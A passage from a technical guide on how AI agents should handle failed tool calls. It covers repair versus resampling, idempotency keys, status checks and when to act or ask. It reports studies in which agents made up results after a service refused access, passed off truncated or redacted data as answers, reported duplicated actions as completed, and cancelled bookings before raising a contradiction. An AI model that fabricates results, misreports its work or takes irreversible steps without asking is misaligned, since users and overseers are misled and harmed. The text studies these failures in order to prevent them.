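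Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, ran a more controlled test with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. They chose problems that Qwen3.6-27B rarely solved in one attempt, gave the model a fixed failed proof for each, and varied what the retry prompt contained. They did the same with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a specialist model, using its own failed proofs. Each model had four tries per prompt. The table shows how many problems the models solved.

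| Added to the prompt | Qwen (of 167) | DeepSeek-Prover (of 137) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 45 | 34 |
| Notice of failure | 33 | 35 |
| Notice and failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Notice, failed proof and its error | 40 | 12 |
| Notice and error, without the proof | 41 | 30 |
| Notice and another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |

The harm came from showing the models their own failed proofs, since showing them a failed proof of a different theorem was much less harmful. DeepSeek-Prover copied its failed proof exactly in 60.8% of its tries, and Qwen did so in 16.6%.

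Unlike Verma's test output, the error message clearly helped Qwen once the failed proof was in the prompt. Error messages from other problems helped much less, so Qwen was using information specific to the failed proof. Most of the gain came from 50 problems where the failed proof used the syntax of an older version of Lean. The error message pointed to the obsolete code and raised the number of these problems Qwen solved from 8 to 25. Even so, the gain only offset the harm of showing the failed proof, and repair didn't beat resampling.

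Repair had no advantage in longer runs either. Li and Li gave each model up to 64 attempts at 11 problems, adding each failed proof and its error to the prompt. Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of these runs, compared with 62.8% for resampling, though with so few problems that gap could be due to chance. DeepSeek-Prover succeeded in 24.5%, compared with 75.3% for resampling. Repair calls to Qwen averaged about 9,100 input tokens and resampling calls only 115, so repair fell further behind when both methods were limited to 200,000 tokens.

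### Recovery during a run

A model writing a program or proof can start over from the same prompt, but an agent in the middle of a task often can't, because its earlier actions may have changed a page or a file. Its failures usually stay in the conversation, and many agents still recover.

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, found that agents corrected 725 of the 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs without outside help. The agents recovered from 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. The median recovery took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but the slowest took 78. On the desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 60.9% and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 45.6%. The web runs used a different model, GPT-5, so the tasks may not explain the gap between desktop and web recovery rates.

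Seeing an earlier failure may even help. After correcting one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type in the same run, compared with 47.5% of errors of other types, though some types of error may be easier to fix. The study didn't test resampling, so we can't tell whether starting over would have worked better, but it shows that capable agents can often recover from a failed action that stays in their context.

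Removing a failed call can also cause problems. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on failed tool calls, adding a note that described the failure and advised the model to retry, correct the call or tell the user. When no retry could help, Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases with the ordinary history. It stopped in only 2% of cases when the note replaced the failed call and was placed at the end of the user's original request. When the call stayed and the note followed it as a new message, the model stopped every time.

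The note's position probably mattered more than deleting the call. Across all the models, deleting the call but keeping the note as a separate message lowered performance by only 2 to 4 points. Except with two Llama models, Woo and colleagues found almost no difference between the two ways of delivering the note in these synthetic tests.

### Why the studies disagree

Larger models generally lose less from repair, but size isn't the only factor. A 7B model roughly broke even on Verma's problems, while the 27B model in Li and Li's study did much worse when it saw its failed proof. Task difficulty probably explains much of the difference. Llama 3.3 70B solved 83% of the HumanEval problems on its first attempt, so its failures were probably often close to correct. Li and Li chose problems where the model nearly always failed, and a bad proof is a poor starting point. This explanation fits Verma's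 finding about first attempts, but it relies on comparing different studies.

Useful feedback is another reason to choose repair. Arimbur's models eventually repaired about 77% of programs that failed because of an undefined name, which the error message identifies, but only about 45% of programs that ran and gave a wrong answer on a HumanEval test. A list of valid alternatives can help more than either kind of feedback, as Ray and Goyal found in text games.

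Discarding the failed attempt was the best choice for Verma's smaller models at a temperature of 0.8, but it led to the most repetition in Gumaan's test at 0. Temperature accounts for this contradiction, the sharpest among the results, because a model given the same prompt again normally needs a temperature above 0 to write something different.

None of these studies compared repair with resampling on the best models of late 2026, so the penalty for showing a failed attempt may be smaller or absent in those models.

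### What to change before the next attempt

A retry is pointless unless something differs from the previous attempt, whether through randomness, new information in the prompt or a change in an outside system. Resampling relies on randomness, so it needs a temperature above 0. Gumaan's results suggest that for small models, the failed call shouldn't be the only change to the prompt.

A builder can also have the model start over but give it some information. Aphale and Singh (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* with a 7B model that wrote programs for a simulated robot arm. After each failure, they reset the scene and allowed up to five retries. Plain resampling recovered from 68.3% of the failures. Writing a new program with short instructions, such as to lift the object after grasping it, recovered from 85.3%. Showing the model its failed program and asking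 for an edit recovered from 21.4%, although the edit prompt was also worded differently.

The instructions worked just as well when they came from a different kind of failure. They were mostly good general advice, so a builder could put them in the first prompt. In a separate test, a prompt with fixed guidance raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%, though the prompt's general wording had also changed. On a task where the robot had to grip a nut by its rim, incorrect instructions to grip the center cut recovery from 97.5% to 82.5%.

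When the model can regenerate an output from scratch, a sensible default is to discard the failed attempt, keep a short note of any rule it broke, and sample again. The note may not help, since Li and Li found no clear benefit from a correct error message without the failed proof, but it adds little to the prompt. Repair probably makes more sense when a long output is mostly right and the error identifies the faulty part, such as one field that is a few characters too long. These studies didn't test that case directly.

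For longer searches, it can help to split the query budget across separate runs. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models a fixed number of queries to find the best solution in a hidden landscape. The models tended to settle on an early idea and search close to it. In one task, which involved exploring a tree with hidden rewards on its branches, GPT-5 with little reasoning reached 63% of the maximum reward in one run of 48 queries, while the best of four separate 12-query runs reached 94% on average. Splitting helped less consistently on the other two tasks. For a smaller model, replacing the history with periodic summaries also helped on all three tasks.

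### When to search or ask

If an agent repeats a call and gets the same result, the call gives it no new information. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as a step with the same tool, arguments and observation as an earlier step. Code can check for this without calling a model. Comparing the observation matters because an agent that checks a job's progress every minute may have good reason to repeat the same call.

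Such loops are common in failed runs. In *Stop Going in Circles* (2026), 48% of all steps in failed runs of ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, repeated the same action in the same state for at least the third time. But 14 of the 44 runs with such repetition still succeeded, so an agent caught in a loop should change course rather than give up.

How an agent should respond to a failed call depends on the cause. A dropped connection may justify waiting and repeating the call, if that is safe. If the error names a bad argument, the agent should correct it. If the agent lacks permission, it should tell the user. In a small test by Woo and colleagues, a coding agent needed data from a service that refused access. Without guidance, the agent wrote a file of made-up results in 5 of 12 runs. With a note telling it to report the problem, it reported the problem in all 12.

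Another attempt doesn't help when the agent lacks a fact it needs. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a team of agents that had to work out how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The web pages they had extracted didn't contain the weather records, so a plain rerun, a retry after self-reflection and a retry with a critic's comments all failed. The agents needed to search for another source.

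The agent should get a few more steps when an error could clear up by itself, since the median recovery in Duan and colleagues' study took two or three. More steps won't help when only the user knows the missing fact, so for the meeting with Jack, the code should ask the user as soon as the duration comes back null.

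## Checking what happened before repeating an action

Before repeating a tool call, an agent needs to know whether the first call worked, because a repeat can charge a card or send an email twice. The error message often doesn't show whether the first call went through. Retrying a failed program or proof is harmless, because the earlier attempt changed nothing outside the conversation.

### Why an error doesn't show that an action failed

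Suppose an agent renews a subscription by charging a customer $1,200, an example adapted from Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*. The run can go wrong like this:

1. The agent sends the charge to the payment service.
2. The service charges the card and sends a reply.
3. The connection drops, and the reply never arrives.
4. The agent's code stops waiting and reports a timeout.
5. The retry loop sends the same request again, and the service charges the card again.

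The customer has now paid $2,400. The second reply reports a success, so the trace shows an ordinary recovery from a timeout.

The agent would have received the same timeout if the first request had never reached the service, and then retrying would have been correct. The request could also be queued at the service, in which case the charge will go through later. The timeout is identical in all three cases, so the agent can't tell them apart by reasoning further.

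According to *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, a client that never connected can safely retry, but a connection that breaks partway through leaves the outcome unknown. In *Advanced error handling*, Stripe also advises developers to treat the outcome as unknown after an HTTP 500, the general code for a server fault, because the operation may have taken effect anyway.

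### Idempotency keys and status checks

An operation is *idempotent* if repeating it has no further effect. Marking a ticket as closed is idempotent, but charging a card isn't. An *idempotency key* is a unique value that the client attaches to every attempt at one operation, so that the server can recognize a repeat. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes how a server should respond. A repeat should get a reply consistent with the original request's result if that request has finished, or a conflict error if it is still running. If the same key arrives with different details, such as another amount, the server should reject the request.

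A *status check* reads the service's records without changing them, for example by listing the customer's charges. The table shows how many times the customer pays under each approach.

| What happened to the first request | Retry blindly | Check, then retry if no charge appears | Retry with the same key |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It succeeded, but the reply got lost | 2 | 1 | 1 |
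| It is still running during the check | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| It succeeded, but the records are out of date | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If the request carried an idempotency key, the agent should resend the identical request after a timeout, and it doesn't need to find out whether the first attempt went through. Without a key, it should check the status first. If the charge appears in the records, the agent should move on, but a missing charge doesn't prove that the request failed.

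Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that status checks alone can't rule out duplicates. Suppose an agent without a key always completes the task within time $T$ of the timeout when the first request never runs. In that case, it must resend the request at some point. Now suppose the first request does run, but after a delay longer than $T+\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the time a new charge takes to appear in the records. Until the agent resends, every check returns the same result as if the first request had never run. The agent therefore resends in this case too, and both requests take effect.

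Checks are enough if the service guarantees a maximum processing time, because the agent can wait that long, plus $\lambda$, before checking. In Li's simulations, code that waited 120 seconds before checking got 99% of runs right when delayed requests took 90 seconds. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, code that waited an hour got only 84% right, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. Code that attached a key to every action got 94% right in 1.5 minutes.

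Stripe keeps idempotency keys for at least 24 hours under the main version of its API. A repeated request can start a new charge if the server has already deleted the key or if the repeat uses a new one. After an HTTP 500, the server returns the same stored error to every repeat with that key, so repeating the request is safe but doesn't show whether the charge went through, and the developer has to look it up.

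The service must also honor the key. Sah and colleagues tested two small Llama models on 12 simulated workflows in which an action succeeded but the reply got lost. When code simply resent failed calls, 53.33% of trials produced a duplicate. Attaching keys lowered the rate only to 45.42%, because just three of the 12 services honored them. Those three produced no duplicates, while five of the others produced one in every trial.

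### Having code check before it retries

A builder can put a wrapper, a layer of code, around each tool to decide whether to retry, instead of leaving that decision to the model. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested such a wrapper with a Gemini Flash-Lite model on two simulated office tasks. In the customer task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the invoice task, it had to update an invoice row and create a matching record.

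The simulator injected four kinds of fault at random. A request could time out after the agent had sent it, a read could return old data, an operation could finish only partly, or an operation could conflict with another change. The probabilities of these faults, in that order, were 5%, 5%, 3% and 2% at the low level, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% at the medium level, and 35%, 25%, 15% and 10% at the high level. The tests of both versions of the agent used the same sequence of random seeds.

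After an ambiguous reply, the wrapper waits briefly and runs a status check written for that action. If the check finds the intended result, the wrapper reports success. If the result is absent, the wrapper resends the call at most once, with the same key. If the check is inconclusive, the wrapper waits and checks again. The check has to cover every required field, because a partly completed operation can leave a record without its amount.

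Each row of the table compares 25 runs without the wrapper to 25 runs with it.

| Task and fault level | Runs with a duplicate, without → with wrapper | Successful runs, without → with wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 20% → 0% | 92% → 100% |
| Customer, medium | 44% → 16% | 84% → 100% |
| Customer, high | 72% → 20% | 64% → 100% |
| Invoice, low | 32% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% → 16% | 96% → 96% |
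| Invoice, high | 76% → 20% | 96% → 100% |

Duplicates fell in every row, but on the customer task the drop was statistically significant only at the high fault level. The success rate rose significantly only on the customer task at the high fault level. Some runs with duplicates also seem to have counted as successes, since the wrapped agent succeeded in every customer run even when a fifth of the runs contained a duplicate.

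The agent without the wrapper was a weak baseline, because its prompt told it to retry without checking and to leave out keys. The experiment therefore shows the harm of blind retries better than it shows what a wrapper would add to an ordinary agent. In a separate test on the customer task, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs and produced duplicates in 20%. With the full wrapper, the rates were about 72% and 28%, so the check probably accounts for most of the benefit.

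Li tried a similar wrapper on stronger models and found little benefit. The share of runs in which every action happened exactly once stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5 and fell from 79% to 78% for GPT-6 Sol. Even for the weakest of the four models tested, it rose only from 59% to 62%.

Strong models gain little because they already check. Across 25,930 runs with simulated services for payments, email, tickets and similar jobs, the six most capable models Li tested duplicated an action in 0.5% of cases where the reply got lost. But when the request was still running, they duplicated it in 56% of cases, because they checked, found nothing and sent it again. All 123 agents that paused for at least a minute before resending still caused a duplicate, nearly always because they had waited for the records to update but hadn't allowed time for the request itself to finish.

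An unreliable check can lead to more duplicated actions than no check at all. When these models could read the records, they duplicated 28–31% of the actions that had no key. When they had no way to check, they duplicated only 13%, because they asked a human operator in 87% of cases.

Changing the services made the largest difference. When Li let every action accept a key, four models attached one in 98% of runs without being told to, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the retry. The automatic retries in many client libraries are reasonable for requests to a model, but when applied to these tools, they cut the share of runs with every action done exactly once from 72% to 50%, because they sent requests again before the model could check what had happened.

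Li's tasks all included an instruction to perform each action exactly once. When Li removed this instruction, the duplicate rate for faults that a check could resolve rose from 12% to 22%, mostly because of the weaker models. Ordinary prompts rarely include such an instruction, so real agents may do worse than these figures suggest.

### Judging the decision as well as the outcome

An agent that retries without checking whether the first request succeeded will sometimes complete the task without a duplicate, because the first request happened to fail. In a test that scores only the outcome, this luck looks like good judgment. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) avoids this by scoring each decision in every hidden state that fits what the agent saw.

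In each test, a model has just received a timeout while starting an automated build, opening an issue, publishing a release or posting a review comment. A lookup finds no sign of the action. Either the request failed for good, or it is still running, or it succeeded and the lookup is out of date. The simulator runs the model's decision in all three states. An unprotected retry gives the right result if the request failed for good, but creates a duplicate in the other two states. Leaving the matter unresolved never causes a duplicate, but the action never happens if the request failed for good.

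The benchmark counts a retry as justified only if a valid key protects it, or if there is proof that the original request ended without an effect and can't have one later. Of the 1,728 decisions Liu and colleagues collected, 960 tested how the prompt's wording affects the choice and 768 tested how the order of the options affects it.

In the wording tests, the prompt explained the rules in full and gave the original request's key. Retrying with that key always completed the task safely. Some prompts also included a line with a second key, which offered no protection. GPT-5.6 Luna made 40 decisions with each version.

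| Line added to the prompt | Retried with the valid key | Retried with the useless key | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key: key-B." | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string: key-B." | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation): key-B." | 22 | 0 | 18 |

Two sibling models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, used the valid key in all 40 decisions with every version. The pattern for Luna held when the researchers tried three more phrasings of each kind. Luna used the valid key in 27 of 120 decisions when the line offered a "recovery key" and in 113 of 120 when the line neutrally mentioned another key string.

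Calling a useless key a "recovery key" is misleading, so Luna was partly following a bad hint. But the line that explicitly said the key was unrelated also stopped Luna from finishing the task in 18 of 40 cases. Counting duplicates would not reveal this, because neither that version nor the "alternative" version produced any. Liu and colleagues ran all these tests with the models' reasoning switched off, and Luna might be less sensitive to wording when reasoning is on.

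The order tests offered no key, and the model chose between retrying, stopping, waiting and leaving the matter unresolved. The tests gave Terra and the older GPT-5.4 the options in all 24 orders. Both models chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when that option came first, mainly on the build and review-comment tasks. In one version of the prompt, GPT-5.4 retried in 58% of cases when the option came first and in 85% otherwise. Liu and colleagues don't say which rate is better, since these prompts didn't include the fact that the lookup could be out of date. Still, the order of a list shouldn't affect whether an agent repeats an action, and a builder can test for this by shuffling the options.

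### When the agent makes up the result

Besides repeating a call too readily, an agent can fail to retry or check at all, and report a value that the tool never returned. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) measured this in 2,100 runs by four agents that worked with real files and databases and a local web server, with injected faults. In 17.3% of the runs, the agent stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent reported their sum, 32,000, as the total revenue, when the correct figure was 48,750.

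For faults that persist however often the agent tries, Kaynar and colleagues compared the outcomes by the number of retries.

| Retries of the failing call | Runs | Fabricated | Admitted failure or gave no answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1,322 | 20.7% | 34.3% | 45.1% |
| 2 | 84 | 11.9% | 69.0% | 19.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 7.0% | 82.2% | 10.9% |

The table counts only retries of calls that visibly failed, so it doesn't show that retrying makes agents more honest. A call that returns truncated data is reported as a success, so an agent that accepts the data has no visible failure to retry, and its run falls in the top row. Truncated and otherwise incomplete results had the highest fabrication rate of any fault, at 38.3%. The runs with three or more retries all involved a visible error, which is harder to mistake for data than a truncated result.

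Most of the pattern disappears when runs with similar faults are compared. When the tool denied access, agents fabricated in 11–15% of runs, regardless of how often they retried. When the tool returned bad data, agents repeated the call more than once in only 55 of 609 runs, too few to show whether repeating it helps.

The content of a tool's reply appears to affect how often agents make up values. In a controlled test, Kaynar and colleagues kept the tasks and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated values in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data and in 16.0% after a message that the data was unavailable. Instructing agents never to make up values lowered the overall rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but it didn't help with incomplete results, probably because the agents hadn't noticed that anything was missing.

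Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper divide between visible and hidden failures in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They wrote 1,024 questions about fictional company systems, such as what an account's balance was, and forced the model to call a tool that always returned one of eight types of unusable result. The main analysis used the 688 questions that asked for a value the tool was supposed to provide.

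Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to base its answer on the tool's value, answered 14.10% of these questions dishonestly. Nearly all of those answers were fabrications, and the rest gave a false reason for refusing. The rate was zero when the tool's reply had the status "error", but when the status was "ok" it ranged from 3.5% for truncated replies to 45.3% for values replaced with a redaction marker. The count includes answers that passed on the marker or some garbled text as if it were the value, which a person would probably notice but another program might not.

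Sethi and colleagues then required the model to write a line before its answer stating whether retrieval was OK or had FAILED. Dishonest answers fell to 0.87%. Because every retrieval result in the benchmark was unusable, the test couldn't show whether the line also makes the model reject good data. Sethi and colleagues also suggest having code turn empty or redacted results into explicit errors before the model sees them, but they didn't test this.

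### What to do after an ambiguous failure

Preparation starts before the call. If the service accepts idempotency keys, the code should create one for each action and store it, so that every attempt uses the same key even if the program restarts. After a failure, the agent or the code around it can follow these steps:

1. Classify the failure. If the client never connected, or the service rejected the request before running it, the action didn't happen, and the agent can fix the problem and try again. Treat a timeout, a dropped connection or an HTTP 500 as unknown. Treat a "successful" reply with missing or unreadable data as a failed read, and don't answer from it.
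2. Check the state. Look for the exact result, not just a similar record. For the meeting with Jack, that means an event with the right date, start time, duration and attendees. Allow time for both the request to finish and the records to update. After a timeout with a valid key, the agent can skip this step, because resending is safe.
3. Retry only if it is safe. The agent needs either the original key, with the same details and before the key expires, or confirmation from the service that the first request ended without an effect and can't take effect later. The usual cap on retries still applies.
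4. Ask if the outcome is still unknown. The question should go to someone who can see the service's records, since the user who requested the renewal may not know whether the charge went through.
5. Stop if nobody can answer, and list the action as uncertain in the final report. Li's agents rarely did this. In 90% of the runs where they had duplicated an action, they reported the task as completed.

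## Letting the model choose to act or ask

In a self-check, the model decides whether to act or ask. This takes only a sentence or two in the prompt, and an agent can end up with a version of it by default.

### Four ways to offer the choice

For the meeting with Jack, the builder could have the model return its choice in a JSON field:

```
{
  "missing": ["date", "duration"],
  "action": "ask",
  "message": "Which day should I book, and for how long?"
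}
```

Ordinary code reads the `action` field and either sends the message to the user or creates the event. The field has a fixed set of options, so its values are easy to log and count.

A looser design accepts either a question or a result, as in the Pydantic example where the agent returns a box or plain text. Agents with tools often work this way without anyone planning it. By default, Anthropic's interface lets Claude decide whether to call a tool or write text, so Claude can always ask which day the user meant. The drawback is that code can't easily distinguish between text replies that are questions, refusals or reports that the job is done.

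A builder can also accidentally remove the option to ask. One setting forces Claude to call a tool, and another forces it to call a particular one. Anthropic says that in both cases the model writes no text before the call, "even if explicitly asked to do so". If the builder forces a call to the booking tool, the agent has to fill in the date field even if it doesn't know the date.

Alternatively, the builder can define a tool for asking the user, such as `ask_user`, alongside the booking tool. The model can then ask even when it is required to call a tool, and the question appears in the trace like any other tool call. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, a guide to its current models, describes an asynchronous version that lets the model ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. While the user decides on a day, the calendar agent could look up when Jack is free that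 week.

Any of these designs can include an instruction to check each required argument before calling the tool, such as "Before you create an event, go through the date, start time, duration and attendees. If the user hasn't given a value or made it clear from context, ask for it." The tool's schema determines which arguments are required. If the duration is optional and defaults to 30 minutes, the model has little reason to ask about it, so a builder can prevent some questions by editing the schema.

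### What happens inside the call

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. When the model reaches the `action` field, it assigns a probability to each possible value. Suppose it gives "ask" 0.6 and "book" 0.4. At temperature 0 it will always ask, and at temperature 1 it will ask about 60% of the time. The model never has to output its confidence or the confidence it would need to act. It has a threshold only in the sense that it tends to act above some level of confidence and ask below it.

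The order of the fields can matter. In the example above, the model lists the missing facts before it chooses, so the list can influence the choice, which it couldn't do if `action` came first. Even with this order, the model can still list the date as missing and then book the meeting. Field order probably matters less for models that reason before they reply, because they can assess the request before writing any field. The order of the options in the prompt can also shift the choice, as it did when models decided whether to retry after a timeout.

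With some models, a builder could read the probabilities of "ask" and "book" directly. But GPT-6.2 doesn't support the setting for token probabilities, according to OpenAI's guide. With models like this, the only way to find the threshold is to run many cases and count how often the model asks.

### What developers recommend

OpenAI's guide offers prompts that builders can copy into their own. One tells the model to stop for clarification only if it is "concretely blocked", it is about to do something irreversible or destructive, the scope of the task changes significantly, or the user needs to make a decision. Another reads, "Make reasonable, reversible assumptions to carry work forward and state them". Under these prompts, the model should probably guess the duration of the meeting with Jack if the event appears only on the user's own calendar, and ask for it if the booking sends Jack an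 invitation.

This advice partly accounts for the stakes, since a mistake usually does less harm if the user can undo it. But the model still has to decide what counts as "reasonable" or "significant", and two models can interpret the same words differently. According to the guide, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear, but Anthropic's documentation warns that its smaller Haiku models "may infer missing parameters".

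The threshold for asking can also change between versions, so an agent may ask more or less often after a model upgrade even if its prompt stays the same. According to the technology site KOCPC, OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stop and ask when information is incomplete, sometimes about details that hardly affect the result. Listing what the model may assume and what it must confirm is a better remedy than a general instruction not to ask questions.

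### Measuring the hidden threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, measured this threshold in eight models. The models predicted human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then chose to act on the prediction or escalate to a person. If escalating costs $c_\ell$, a wrong action costs $c_w$ and a right one costs nothing, the model should escalate when its chance of being right is below

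$$\tau^*=1-\frac{c_\ell}{c_w}.$$

This is another form of the earlier rule for asking. In that case, a mistake was worse than a success by $G+L=50$ and asking a question reduced the payoff by 2, so the threshold was $1-2/50=0.96$.

To find the threshold a model was actually using, the researchers controlled how sure it should be by adding a hint to each case. The hint gave the accuracy of a simple rule, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers then plotted how often the model escalated against the accuracy in the hint and fitted a straight line. The model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which that line crosses a 50% escalation rate. A model with a threshold of 80% tends to act when the rule's accuracy is above 80% and to escalate when it is below.

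The last column of this table gives the ratio $c_w/c_\ell$ for which each threshold would be correct, calculated from the formula.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
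| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

GPT-5-mini behaved as if a mistake were about twice as bad as escalating, and GPT-5-nano as if it were 11 times as bad, although the prompt didn't say how bad either was. The two differ by 38 points despite coming from the same family. The two Qwen models differ by 25 points in the opposite direction, with the larger one escalating more. A builder therefore can't guess a model's threshold from its size or its maker. For the last two models, the fitted line stayed above 50% even at perfect accuracy.

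These figures are rough summaries, because a straight line hides that several models' escalation rates went up and down as accuracy rose. The models also chose whether to escalate in a second message, after seeing their own prediction, whereas a self-check combines the prediction and the choice in one call. Escalating also hands the decision to a person, whereas an agent that asks the user a question still has to use the answer.

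An agent can also have the right threshold but misjudge its own accuracy. If it overestimates its chance of being right by 10 points and escalates below 75%, it will act whenever its true chance is above 65%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the models' confidence from how often they escalated without a hint. The models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and case type. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but only because its errors canceled out. It underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on some loan cases and overestimated it by up to 27 points on some cases about toxic comments.

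### Stating the costs

One remedy is to state the costs in the prompt. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. The table shows how often each model chose the option with the lower expected cost.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
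| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs and letting the model reason before it chooses did little for Qwen separately, but together they raised its score by about 17 points. GPT-5-mini benefited from each change and gained about 22 points from both. A builder who states the costs should therefore also let the model reason. Even with both changes, GPT-5-mini chose wrongly about one time in eight, on a problem that requires only one multiplication and one comparison.

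Fine-tuning nearly eliminated these errors. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to get the error rate from the accuracy in the hint, multiply it by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result is above 1. The trained model chose correctly in at least 98% of cases on every dataset, including movie recommendations, which it hadn't seen in training.

However, the model had learned only to do the arithmetic. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from that. Its score fell to about 84% overall and to 48–68% at a cost ratio of four, where the exact accuracy matters most. Real requests rarely come with an accuracy figure, and if one were available, a line of code could do the calculation.

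### Testing both sides of the choice

A test of whether a self-check works needs both underspecified and complete requests, because an agent that always asks would get a perfect score on underspecified requests alone. Preferably, the requests come in matched pairs that differ by a single fact, such as "Schedule a meeting with Jack at 11:30 for 30 minutes" with and without "on Tuesday". The agent gets a pair right only if it asks when the day is missing and acts when the day is given.

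The following made-up results show four agents on such pairs. The last column assumes that an agent's errors on the two halves of a pair are independent.

| Agent | Asks when the day is missing | Asks when the day is given | Overall asking rate | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Never asks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Asks at random | 45% | 45% | 45% | 25% |
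| Usually notices | 80% | 10% | 45% | 72% |

The last two agents ask equally often, but only one asks because the day is missing. A builder can make similar pairs by copying real requests and deleting one fact from each copy.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of this kind, with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The environments have tools for jobs such as booking travel and managing files. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other task changes one thing in the request, the tools or the environment so that the agent should refuse or ask, for example by removing a required detail, breaking a tool or making two records contradict each other. Code checks whether the agent carried out the action in question, and an LLM judges whether its final reply refused or asked. For tasks that only require a report, the LLM's judgment determines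 the result.

Seventeen models attempted every task once. The table shows the percentage of pairs they got right, averaged over the test's eight categories, and the percentage for the category where a required detail was missing.

| Model | All categories | Missing detail |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5 | 69.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4 | 55.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.4 | 57.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5 | 60.5 |
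| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.7 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5 | 49.6 | 41.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.7 | 51.4 |
| GLM-5 | 47.8 | 49.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 46.2 | 49.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.9 | 46.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 41.9 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41.4 | 51.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.7 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9 | 51.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.4 | 51.8 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 | 43.8 |

On average, the models got 80.6% of tasks right when they should act and 59.1% when they should hold back. The top two had almost the same overall score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.5% of the acting tasks and 65.4% of the holding-back tasks right, while Claude Opus 4.7 got 76.5% and 79.0%. Gemini 3 Flash leaned furthest toward action, with 91.7% and 43.6%, so a test of task completion alone would rank it above the top two.

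Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5.1 got fewer pairs right than GPT-5, and only GPT-5.5 got clearly more. The test doesn't include the GPT-6 models.

The models' accuracy depended heavily on the type of problem. They got 67% of pairs right when the agent lacked a necessary tool but only 28% when two sources contradicted each other. Conflicting records, like a failed tool call that returns an "ok" status, carry no explicit sign of a problem. In the categories where the problem became visible during the task, the agent had seen it in a tool result and continued anyway in 74% of failures.

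The models were also no more careful when an action would change something. They held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that asked for a change and 61.8% of those that asked only for a report. This suggests that the models' threshold for acting doesn't rise much with the stakes unless the prompt raises it.

In 19.7% of the runs where the agent should have refused or asked, it simply went ahead. In 17.8%, it didn't act but also didn't tell the user about the problem. In 2.6%, it acted and then refused or raised the problem in its reply. For instance, seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A self-check that runs only when the agent writes its final reply would be too late here, so the instruction has to apply before each irreversible step.

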